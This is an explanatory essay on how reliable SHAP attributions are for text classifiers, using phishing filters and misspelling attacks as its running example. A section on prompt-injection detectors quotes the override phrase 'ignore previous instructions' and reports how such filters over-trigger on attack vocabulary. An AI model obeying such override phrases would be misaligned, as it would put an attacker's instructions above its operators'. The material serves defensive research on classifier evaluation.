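A developer can make masked text familiar to the classifier by including it in the training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left. This lowered accuracy on unmasked text by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of placeholder made almost no difference.

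Training on masked text changed how important the top tokens appeared. Hase and colleagues measured this with comprehensiveness, the average fall in confidence when the highest-ranked tokens are removed. For tokens ranked by LIME on a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the fall was 52 points in ordinary classifiers and 36 points in those trained on masked text. Part of the fall in the ordinary classifiers was probably a reaction to unfamiliar input. The study did not include SHAP, but SHAP hides tokens in much the same way as LIME.

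This remedy takes little effort, but it has drawbacks. It produces a new classifier, so the attributions no longer describe the developer's original one. It also teaches the classifier to label texts that may no longer contain the evidence for their label. A phishing email reduced to 5% of its tokens may contain nothing suspicious, yet it keeps the label "phishing", which encourages the classifier to guess from whatever is left. Hase and colleagues add that they cannot guarantee that the training removes all influence of the random seed.

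### Words that matter together

SHAP gives each token a single number, which cannot show whether a word matters by itself or only in combination with other words. For example, three made-up phishing filters could give the words in "gift card" the same SHAP values even if the first filter reacts only when both words are present, the second adds a fixed amount to its score for each word, and the third reacts just as strongly to either word alone as to both.

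| Visible words | Filter that needs both | Filter that adds them | Filter that needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| gift | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| card | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| gift, card | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **SHAP value of each word** | **0.40** | **0.40** | **0.40** |

All three filters have the same SHAP values on the clean text. If an attacker misspells "card" so badly that each filter responds as if the word were a placeholder, the phishing score drops to 0.10 in the first filter, which misses the email, and to 0.50 in the second, which is left undecided, but stays at 0.90 in the third. A developer who looked only at the SHAP values of the clean text could not have told the filters apart.

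For two words, the missing information is an interaction value, which equals the score with both words, minus the two scores with only one word, plus the score with neither. It is 0.80 for the filter that needs both words, zero for the filter that adds their effects, and −0.80 for the filter that needs either word. The shapiq library calculates interaction values for larger groups, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, and long emails also contain interactions among three or more words.

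*Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection and another about missing features. If a method replaces a hidden word with words that fit the visible text, it can credit a word that the model ignores. If it chooses the replacement without regard to that text, the model is run on unrealistic inputs.

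Suppose a filter uses only the word "gift", and "gift" and "card" always appear together in real mail. With realistic filling, a visible "card" implies "gift", so "card" alone raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90. Each word then gets a SHAP value of 0.40, although the filter doesn't use "card". With placeholders, "gift" gets 0.80 and "card" gets 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that Shapley's uniqueness theorem fixes how to divide the credit only once someone has decided what the output is for each set of visible features. Different decisions give different values, so the theorem does not single out one attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi favour replacing hidden features with fixed baseline values, which is essentially what SHAP's text masker does.

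SHAP's developers responded to this criticism in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a model computes should break the link between features, while someone studying the world that produced the data may want to keep it. A developer testing a hardened filter wants to know what the model computes, so placeholders are the better choice, even though they produce strange texts.

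### Credit for a feature that could not have changed the label

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a broad criticism of Shapley values based on logic. It uses sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that if those features keep their values, the label stays the same whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

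One of their examples has three features, each either 1 or 0. If the first is 1, the output copies the second, and if the first is 0, the output copies the third. For the input 1, 0, 1, the output is 0. The first two features guarantee this, so the third is irrelevant. Yet the third has a Shapley value of 1/8, while the first two have −1/4 and −3/8. For the input 1, 1, 1, the first feature is relevant but has a value of zero, because its positive and negative effects in different combinations of features cancel out.

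Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features, treating every input as equally likely. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero value for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for at least one input. Ranking failures were less frequent per input. Each function has 16 inputs, and the researchers counted 105,184 ranking failures over 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about one for every ten.

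The problem also occurs outside artificial functions. In decision trees trained on six public datasets, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3.1% and 59.4% of inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up, reports the same problem for 151 of 768 inputs to a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the theoretical result to yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

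A feature that the classifier always ignores has a Shapley value of zero, by the dummy property. The third feature in the example gets credit because it determines the output whenever the first is 0, and the Shapley calculation includes those cases because it hides the first feature part of the time. The result is correct as an average over partly hidden inputs, but misleading as an explanation of why this input received its label.

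That is also the natural defence of SHAP, and the *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* discusses it along with others. The paper rejects the suggestion that Shapley values and logical relevance are two different kinds of importance, arguing that no sensible kind of importance could give zero to the only feature that decides a prediction. It answers the complaint that the examples are artificial by arguing that a single counterexample refutes a general theory. Some critics had pointed out that other versions of the Shapley value use fixed baselines, and the paper responds by citing initial experiments in which baselines made the problem worse. This is relevant here because SHAP's text masker uses a baseline.

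These replies refute anyone who reads a high SHAP value as "this word decided the label", but they are weaker against someone who reads it as an average effect and says so. Strict relevance would also be hard to use for email, because the relevant words must guarantee the label "whatever values the remaining features take", which covers every possible combination of other words. Probably only a very large part of an email could do that, so nearly every word would count as relevant.

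The critics have since proposed a repair, described in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). Their program, nuSHAP, keeps Shapley's formula but scores a set of visible features 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the three-feature example with input 1, 0, 1, the first two features then receive 1/2 each and the third receives zero. No known algorithm computes these attributions exactly in polynomial time. In a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva placed neural networks among the models for which, as of 2022, even finding one set that guarantees a prediction was impractical.

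nuSHAP can also check the guarantee against a sample of inputs, which is fast. But two emails seldom have the same words in the same positions, so in a sample of emails even a few words would often appear to guarantee the label simply because no other email contained them.

Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP program with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs to their trained trees. The two methods ranked the features in the same order for only 3.53% of the inputs. This comparison did not involve text or Partition SHAP, but a proof about Shapley values may not hold for a program's approximation of them.

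### What the impossibility theorems cover

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove limits on what attributions can show about how a model would respond if a feature changed. Their theorems cover any method that is both complete (their word for the efficiency property) and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, no rule based on such attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at questions like whether the output changes when a given feature varies near the input.

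This is because, much as in the "gift card" example, a flexible class of models includes some that have the same attributions for an input but respond in opposite ways when the input changes. Someone who has only the attributions cannot tell which model produced them.

A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including contrived ones, so the theorems do not show how often SHAP misleads people about the classifiers that developers actually train. The Polish results show that SHAP can beat random guessing in practice. The theorems also do not cover models restricted to simple forms, or attribution methods that are not both complete and linear. Developers can still answer the question in another way. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating it precisely and running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, a developer who wants to know whether changing "account" to "acc0unt"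 affects the score can make the change and read the new score.

### Classifiers with planted shortcuts

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct attribution. Researchers can still test an attribution method by planting a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being proper evidence for it. They train a classifier on the altered data, confirm that it relies on the shortcut, and check whether the attribution method identifies that shortcut.

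Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, did this for text. In the simplest version, a special token determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens appearing together or on their order. They then checked whether each method ranked the planted tokens at the top. Some popular configurations did poorly even with the single token. The length of the gradient for each token's embedding, a method often dismissed as too simple, worked very well for BERT.

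That result seems inconsistent with the Polish experiment, in which plain gradients did little better than chance. But the tests differ, since in one the target is a token that fully determines the label, and in the other it is words whose misspelling changes the label. Researchers can also reduce an embedding's gradient to one number in several ways, and the choice can affect the ranking. A method's success with one classifier and one kind of evidence is therefore weak support for trusting it elsewhere. Bastings and colleagues mainly compared gradients, integrated gradients and LIME, so their results apply to SHAP only by analogy.

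Some shortcuts are spread across the input rather than located in one part of it. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods on image classifiers trained to depend on planted signals. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know what signal to look for, especially when the signal was diffuse, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not.

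Email length is a similar signal in text. If a filter has learned that short emails are more likely to be phishing, no token's SHAP value will show this, because replacing every token with a mask leaves the number of tokens unchanged. The effect of length is included in the starting value, which developers rarely inspect.

None of the classifiers in these tests was trained to deceive, but a developer can build one that behaves differently on masked inputs, which makes its SHAP values misleading.

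### Which claims about use survive

If a token's SHAP value is not zero, and was calculated with enough runs to separate the token from its neighbours, the filter's score depends on that token in at least one of the masked texts. The value can be zero even if the filter uses the token, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. Neither result shows whether the label depends on the token.

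A claim about real emails needs more support, because SHAP gives most of the weight to texts with many blanks. The comparison closest to a real email hides only the word in question, and it gets just 1% of the weight for a 100-token email. A developer can run this comparison separately. If "account" has a high SHAP value but hiding only that word barely changes the score, other evidence in the email may make the word redundant, or the value may come mainly from how the filter responds to texts with many blanks.

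The ranking of words can also depend on the placeholder used to hide them. If it stays the same with the mask token, an ellipsis and blocked attention, it is less likely to be an artifact of one placeholder. For a filter trained on masked text, a single placeholder may be enough, since Hase and colleagues found little difference between placeholders after such training. For an ordinary filter, the mask token is a reasonable default, and the SHAP value for "account" can be carefully described as the average amount by which the word raises the phishing score when it replaces a mask.

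Across a group of texts, misspelling the words that SHAP ranks highest will usually change more predictions than misspelling random words, as it did in the Polish experiment. For a single email, however, the same SHAP values could come from either a filter that fails after one misspelling or one that does not need the misspelled word at all.

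## Which words a classifier is meant to rely on

The argument's second premise is that the tokens with the highest SHAP values are the intended words. To test this, someone must first decide which words are intended. For "verify your account", most people would choose "verify" and "account", but some would add "your", and that choice can determine whether a filter passes the test.

### A lexicon, annotators or a look at the results

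A developer can write a lexicon before computing any attributions. Li and Liu (2024) did this in *InjecGuard* for filters that detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. They compared word frequencies in known attacks and ordinary requests, and kept the words that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. The final lexicon had 113 words, chosen without using any filter's attributions.

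But a lexicon ignores context. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched a month of posts on the code-hosting site GitHub for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After posts by repository owners and the output of AI review tools were removed, 123 matches remained, and 116 of them were false alarms. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. The same phrase can be proper evidence in one text and irrelevant in another, so a list of intended words should specify where in each text they occur.

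Annotators can take context into account, because they read each text and mark the parts that support its label. Researchers call these parts human rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets of human rationales and distinguishes sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. SHAP spreads credit over everything that affects the score, so comparing it with a rationale that is only sufficient can be misleading. If a review calls a film "dull", "boring" and "a waste of time" and the annotator marks only "dull", a classifier that uses all three will seem to rely on the wrong words. Most of the ERASER datasets mark whole sentences, which is too coarse for a study of single misspelled words.

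Annotators often disagree about which words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on marked words of 0.49 for English posts and 0.62 for Portuguese comments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one English post about immigration, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and the third chose "offensive". The list of intended words for this post depends on how a study combines the three annotators' marks.

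| Rule | Words on the list |
|---|---|
| Marked by all three | immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |
| Marked by at least two | the same four, plus illegal, liberal |
| Marked by anyone | the same six, plus culture, refugees, idiot |

Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked "idiot", so the annotators' disagreement about words comes partly from their disagreement about the label. Researchers can preserve this disagreement by weighting each word by the share of annotators who marked it.

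The easiest method, computing the attributions first and then asking whether the top words look sensible, can confirm almost anything because people are good at finding reasons. If "your" ranks highest, a reader could say that the email addresses the victim personally, and if "the" does, that the email has the stiff wording of a template. If a reader could find such a reason for half the words in an email, ten words picked at random would include about five "sensible" ones, and a report that discussed only those five would look convincing.

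Readers may also change their standards once they have seen the result. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) asked people to rate how plausible an answer to a question was, with or without an argument for or against it, and found that the arguments swayed their ratings. Although a list of top words contains no argument, readers may come up with their own for why those words count as evidence. A developer who has already computed the attributions can reduce this problem by mixing the top words with random words from the same email and asking someone who has not seen the attributions to pick out the evidence.

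Even expert review can be one-sided if it starts from a model's output. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the dataset's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of them problematic. This is good reason to distrust some of the labels, but the researchers did not review posts where the classifier and the annotators made the same mistake.

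### Plausible and faithful attributions

An attribution that credits the intended words is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must test the two properties separately. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when a classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help because the more plausible highlights accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the classifier works.

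Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. DeYoung and colleagues likewise say that agreement with human rationales does not show that a model relied on them. There is still no settled alternative, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

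The second premise is therefore of little use without the first. If SHAP assigns high attributions to "verify" and "account", the filter may rely on those words, or the attributions may be wrong and the filter relies on something else.

### Measuring the share of credit on intended words

A simple score is the intended-word share, the part of the total absolute attribution that falls on the intended words. If *I* is the set of intended words and φ*ᵢ* is the SHAP value of word *i*, then

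intended-word share = Σ |φ*ᵢ*| over the words in *I* ÷ Σ |φ*ᵢ*| over all words

In "verify your account", the words' SHAP values are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.35. If "verify" and "account" are the intended words, their share is 0.65 of 0.85, or 76%. If all three words had equal credit, that share would be 67%, so the filter relies on the intended words only slightly more than it would by chance.

A developer can also compare the intended words with every other set of the same size. The pair "your" and "account" has 65% of the credit, and "verify" and "your" has 59%. The intended pair has the largest share, but a pair chosen at random would rank first one time in three. A long email allows a much stronger test, because the developer can draw thousands of random sets and count how many have a larger share than the intended words. If the intended words are all nouns, verbs and adjectives, the random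 sets should be too. Otherwise the intended words may have a larger share only because the random sets include words like "of" and "the".

The score uses absolute values because positive and negative attributions can cancel. If an intended word has a value of 0.60 and another word has −0.40, the total is 0.20 and the intended word's signed share is a meaningless 300%. With absolute values, its share is 60%. But an intended word then counts the same even if it pushes the classifier's output the wrong way, so a study should also report the signs.

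Words are a better unit than tokens. If a misspelling splits "account" into three tokens, four of the five tokens in the phrase belong to intended words, so equal credit per token would give them a share of 80% instead of 67%. The score could then rise after an attack only because the word broke into more pieces. Adding up the values of the pieces before taking the absolute value avoids this.

Published studies mostly use overlap or ranking scores. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words selected by both the attribution method and the annotators, divided by the number selected by either. IOU F1 counts a selection as a match only if its IOU exceeds one half. Token F1 rises with each correct token and falls with each wrong or missing one. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures the whole ranking and equals 1 when every marked token ranks above every unmarked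 one. For "verify your account", the AUPRC is 1 even though the share of credit is barely above chance.

Scores that need a cut-off can be misleading. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares SHAP values and integrated gradients with human rationales. For its IOU score, it selects every token at or above the median value, which is at least half the text. If annotators marked 5 of 20 tokens, a perfect ranking would score at most 5/10, or 0.5. The paper relies mainly on AUPRC and also compares scores between demographic groups, since the average can be good even when the match is poor for some groups.

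### How well accurate classifiers match human rationales

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of whether accurate classifiers use the words people would choose. Three annotators labelled each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators marked the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post has 23.4, so ranking the tokens at random would give an AUPRC of roughly 0.23.

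The table shows results with LIME attributions. A BiRNN is an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, and this one also learns how much attention to give each word. The second version of each classifier learned from the annotators' marks as well as the labels.

| Classifier | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, labels only | 62.1% | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.650 |
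| BiRNN, labels and marks | 62.9% | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| BERT, labels only | 69.0% | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.747 |
| BERT, labels and marks | 69.8% | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 |

Mathew and colleagues concluded that the most accurate classifiers did not do well on plausibility. This holds for IOU F1, but on the other two scores BERT matched people better than the BiRNN did. All four classifiers ranked the marked words far better than chance. The results suggest that much of the attribution in accurate classifiers falls on words people would choose, though the top few words often differ from the annotators'.

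The attribution method also affects the result. Training on the marks raised the BiRNN's AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841 when Mathew and colleagues used its attention weights as the attributions, but only from 0.650 to 0.685 when they used LIME. The training pushed the attention weights directly towards the marked words, so they were bound to match better. The much smaller gain under LIME suggests that the classifier's use of those words changed less than its attention did.

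Muscato and colleagues compared two more recent ways of training BERT on the same marks. SRA trains the attention weights to match the marks while the classifier learns the labels. MRP first trains the network to predict hidden marks, then trains it on the labels. When both methods used majority marks, their accuracies were close, at 69.6% for SRA and 70.4% for MRP, but IOU F1 was 0.539 for SRA and 0.141 for MRP. AUPRC was almost the same, at 0.753 for SRA and 0.745 for MRP. The IOU F1 and AUPRC figures come from attention weights, and Muscato and colleagues leave SHAP and LIME to future work.

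Training on human rationales does not guarantee robustness either. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) studied models that select part of a text and predict from that part alone. Under an attack that added distracting sentences, models trained on human rationales lost 4 to 10 percentage points more accuracy than similar models trained without them. Misspellings are a different kind of attack, but the result shows that learning to select the right evidence in clean text does not necessarily help a model under attack.

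### Proper evidence and shortcuts

A shortcut and proper evidence can predict the label equally well in the training data, so they cannot be distinguished using statistics from that data. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, mention image classifiers that diagnosed pneumonia from hospital tags on chest X-rays. The tag predicts the disease only as long as sicker patients go to certain hospitals. Ghitu and colleagues penalise the model for responding to features that were annotated as irrelevant before training. Someone who knows the subject has to supply these annotations.

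A useful test for text is whether the label should change if the word appeared in a harmless message. By that test, "your" is weak evidence of phishing, because a genuine bank also writes "your account", yet it was the top token in one phishing experiment. Treating the whole phrase "your account" as the evidence is reasonable if the list of intended words already contained that phrase. But if "your" is added to the list alongside "verify" and "account", every word in the example is intended, so the share of attribution on intended words is 100% for any filter, the same as expected by chance.

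Negation is a stronger reason to list phrases. Suppose a review classifier gives "not unhappy" a 0.70 probability of being favourable. It gives 0.40 when only "not" is visible, 0.10 when only "unhappy" is visible and 0.50 when both are masked. The SHAP value of "not" is then 0.25 and that of "unhappy" is −0.05. A lexicon of emotional words would contain "unhappy" but not "not", so the intended-word share would be 17%, well below the 50% expected by chance, even though the classifier classified the phrase correctly. If the list treats "not unhappy" as one unit, both words count as intended and the share is 100%.

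Names of social groups are harder to judge. Hate speech is by definition aimed at a group, so the group's name is part of the evidence. HateXplain's annotators often marked such names, and "white" was among the three content words they marked most often in offensive posts. But a filter that reacts to the name alone will block harmless posts by and about that group. A high share of SHAP attribution on the words annotators marked cannot rule this out.

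Mathew and colleagues therefore also measured how well each classifier separates abusive from normal posts that mention the same group, since the group's name gives little help there. Training on the marks raised BERT's combined score over ten groups from 0.762 to 0.807, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) masked the group names instead and also report less bias. Both methods may work by making the classifier use more of the surrounding text.

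A phishing filter could reasonably treat the zero in "acc0unt" as a sign of fraud, because banks seldom write the word that way, and some real filters may do so. If SHAP assigns credit to the pieces of "acc0unt", the filter may have recognised either the word or the misspelling. Only recognising the word should count if the test is meant to show that the filter still relies on "account". Misspelling the same word in legitimate emails helps to tell the two apart, because a filter that reacts to the misspelling will give those emails higher phishing scores too.

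### False alarms caused by single words

Injection filters can turn a word that is often proper evidence into a shortcut. Many attacks contain a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", but people also ask whether they can ignore a warning in their code. Li and Liu used their 113 trigger words to create 339 harmless prompts, each with one, two or three of the words. Four openly available filters correctly let through between 0.88% and 56.64% of them.

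Those figures overstate the effect of the words, since three of the four filters also flagged most other harmless prompts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a better test. They removed the three trigger words from each of 113 harmless prompts and ran the filters again. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each filter flagged.

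| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words eliminated more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms but made almost no difference for Deepset. LakeraGuard's flag rate was 49 percentage points higher on the trigger prompts than on the ordinary ones, but removing the words lowered its rate by only 11 points, so most of that gap must come from other differences between the two sets of prompts.

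On real attacks, SHAP could give the highest value to "ignore" both for a filter that bases its decision on the whole instruction and for one that reacts to the word alone, so the intended-word share would be high for both. Telling the two filters apart requires harmless prompts that contain the same word, and training data often lacks them. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a classifier trained only on injection text can learn to associate attack vocabulary with malicious intent.

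Li and Liu found shortcuts in their own filter without using attributions. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot contain an instruction, so any token the filter flagged was a shortcut. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens and retrained the filter from scratch. The retrained filter passed 87.32% of trigger-word prompts, up from 64.31%, and caught 77.39% of attacks, up slightly from 75.95%.

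A low false-alarm rate is not enough either. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran newer, general-purpose safety filters on Li and Liu's prompts. The worst, Granite, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while most of the others stayed close to zero. But these filters look for harmful content in general and may give little weight to the vocabulary of injections. In Li and Liu's tests, one such filter, LlamaGuard3, passed 99.71% of the harmless prompts but caught only 28.28% of the attacks.

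### What to settle before computing attributions

Researchers studying a phishing filter should write down the intended words before anyone sees a SHAP value. At least two people should mark all the evidence in each clean email, not just enough to justify the label, and the researchers should state how they combine the marks. They can then copy each mark to the same position in the misspelled version, so that "acc0unt" gets the mark on "account". The annotators' instructions need rules for function words and negation, and the researchers must decide whether a disguised spelling is itself evidence.

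The study also needs a standard that the filter can fail. For example, it could require the intended words to have a larger share of the credit than 95% of random word sets of the same size, and set a maximum false-alarm rate on legitimate emails that contain the intended words. When it sets this standard, it should also fix the placeholder, the limit on model runs and the choice between probability and log-odds. Otherwise a developer could try several settings and report the one that gives the most sensible-looking words.

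HateXplain's annotators marked no words in normal posts, because a post is usually normal for lack of abuse, not because of any particular word. Most legitimate emails are likewise legitimate because they lack signs of phishing, so the intended-word share can usually test only a filter's phishing predictions.

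## Measuring how far attributions move when a word is misspelled

Once the intended words are on paper, a developer can test the third premise, that the SHAP values stay where they were when an attacker misspells some of the words. This takes more than a subtraction. The two texts contain different tokens, SHAP values vary for reasons unrelated to spelling, and the same pair of results can look steady by one measure and unstable by another. The full procedure has six steps:

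1. Pick one score to explain in both texts, such as the phishing probability.
2. Match each word of the misspelled text to a word of the clean text.
3. Compute one SHAP value per word in each text, with the same settings.
4. Subtract each word's clean value from its value in the misspelled text. The differences are the attribution shift.
5. Summarise the shift with a measure chosen in advance.
6. Compare the result with the shifts that less meaningful changes produce.

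The first step prevents a change of label from being mistaken for a change in the attributions. If a program explains whichever label the filter predicts, and the misspelling flips that label from phishing to legitimate, the program switches to explaining the probability of "legitimate". That probability is one minus the phishing probability, so every SHAP value changes sign. The attributions then seem to reverse even if each word's effect on the phishing probability has barely changed.

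### One value for each word

A tokenizer can output which characters each token covers, so a program can group the tokens into words and match the words by position. An added space complicates this, because "acc ount" looks like two words. The program that makes the misspellings should therefore record which original word each altered character belongs to.

Matching words by their spelling would count every misspelled word as lost. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) show the same problem with a synonym in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*. They changed "vomit" to "puked" and "lot" to "lots" in a patient's message. LIME ranked "vomit" third with a weight of 0.35 before the change, and "puked" third with a weight of 0.34 after it. A measure that compares the words as strings treats "vomit" as missing and "puked" as new, although the weight hardly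 moved. They correct this by giving partial credit for synonyms. Misspellings don't need partial credit, because the developer knows which word each altered word stands for.

If "acc0unt" splits into three tokens with SHAP values of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.075, the developer should add them to get 0.225 for the word. SHAP values divide a total, so a word's share is the sum of its tokens' shares. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up token values this way, and *TokenShapley* (2025) does the same to get a value for a whole sentence. Averaging the three values would give only 0.075. If "account" had a value of 0.35 in the clean text, averaging would make the word appear to lose 79% of its value instead of 36%, and the words' values would no longer add up to the right total. A word that splits into more tokens would seem weaker even if the filter responded to it exactly as before. In *Robustness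 of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) averaged token values when they looked for unimportant words to delete, which tends to make words with many tokens look unimportant.

Summing the credit of a misspelled word's pieces does not undo how the new pieces change SHAP's token tree and the number of mask tokens. The number of pieces also affects each word's credit when the limit on model runs leaves a passage unsplit, because the passage's tokens then share its credit equally. Suppose SHAP stops before splitting "your account", which has a credit of 0.60. In the clean text, each word gets 0.30. If "acc0unt" has three tokens, "your" gets 0.15 and the pieces of "acc0unt" add up to 0.45, so the misspelled word seems to gain credit even though the filter's behavior has not changed.

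A cleaner method is to hide and show whole words, with exactly one mask for each hidden word. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, call this the direct method and summing over tokens the indirect one. They applied the direct method to sentences, and noted that fewer units give more accurate values for the same number of model runs. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) treats each word as one unit in a Shapley calculation, so there are no token values to sum. Developers can do the same in the SHAP library by supplying their own masking function and tree. The library can also replace each run of masked tokens with a single mask. This removes the effect of extra tokens, but the masked text no longer shows how many words are missing.

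### "verify your acc0unt"

Suppose an attacker changes "account" to "acc0unt" in the phrase from the earlier example, and the developer masks whole words. Hiding "acc0unt" then produces the same text as hiding "account", so the filter's score can change only when the altered word is visible. The scores are again made up.

| Visible words | Score with "account" | Score with "acc0unt" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
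| none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| verify | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| your | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| verify, your | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| the altered word | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| verify, the altered word | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| your, the altered word | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| all three | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

With the same weights as before, the value of "acc0unt" is 0.05/3 + 0.20/6 + 0.15/6 + 0.45/3 = 0.225.

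| Word | Clean value | Value after misspelling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify | 0.30 | 0.325 | +0.025 |
| your | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| account / acc0unt | 0.35 | 0.225 | −0.125 |
| **Total** | **0.85** | **0.75** | **−0.10** |

The shifts add up to −0.10, which equals the change in the filter's score from 0.95 to 0.85. The filter still labels the phrase as phishing, and the attribution for "acc0unt" is 64% of the attribution for "account".

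For comparison, if the filter responded to "acc0unt" exactly as it does to a mask, the score for the full phrase would be 0.40 and the label would flip. The SHAP values would be 0.20 for "verify", 0.10 for "your" and zero for "acc0unt".

The indirect method can give a different answer for the same filter. Suppose "acc0unt" splits into two tokens that affect the score only when both are visible. Their Shapley values add up to 0.292, against 0.2875 for "verify" and 0.171 for "your". The misspelled word therefore ranks first, but it ranks second when the developer masks it as a whole. The ranking changes because the tokens contribute only once both are visible. By then, more of the other words tend to be visible than when the whole word is revealed at once, and in this example the misspelled word adds most to the score when the other words are visible. Partition SHAP avoids the discrepancy if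 its tree keeps the two tokens in one group.

### Which words can move

The example follows a general rule based on the linearity of Shapley values. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) illustrates linearity with a football match, in which a player's overall contribution combines their contributions to the two halves. Here, linearity means that the developer can treat the changes in score as a set of scores, and their Shapley values are the attribution shifts.

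Let *a* be the misspelled word and *S* any set of the other words. Let *d*(*S*) be the change in score that the misspelling causes when *a* and the words in *S* are visible. When *a* is hidden, the change is zero. The shift in the value of *a* is then a weighted average of these changes:

Δφ*ₐ* = Σ *w*(*S*) × *d*(*S*)

Here *w*(*S*) is the usual Shapley weight. In the example this is −0.15/3 − 0.10/6 − 0.15/6 − 0.10/3 = −0.125. For any other word *j*, the shift is

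Δφ*ⱼ* = Σ *w*(*S* with *a* added) × [ *d*(*S* with *j* added) − *d*(*S*) ]

and the sum runs over the sets that contain neither *a* nor *j*. The difference in brackets is the change in the interaction between *j* and the misspelled word, that is, in how much more the two words add together than separately. The value of an unaltered word therefore moves only if its interaction with the misspelled word has changed.

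In the example, the interaction of "verify" with the altered word rises from 0.10 to 0.15 when "your" is hidden and from 0.25 to 0.30 when "your" is visible. These two increases of 0.05, weighted by one sixth and one third, give the shift of 0.025. The misspelling does less damage when "verify" is present, perhaps because the context helps the filter recognise the word. The interactions of "your" stay at 0.10 and 0.25, so its value does not change.

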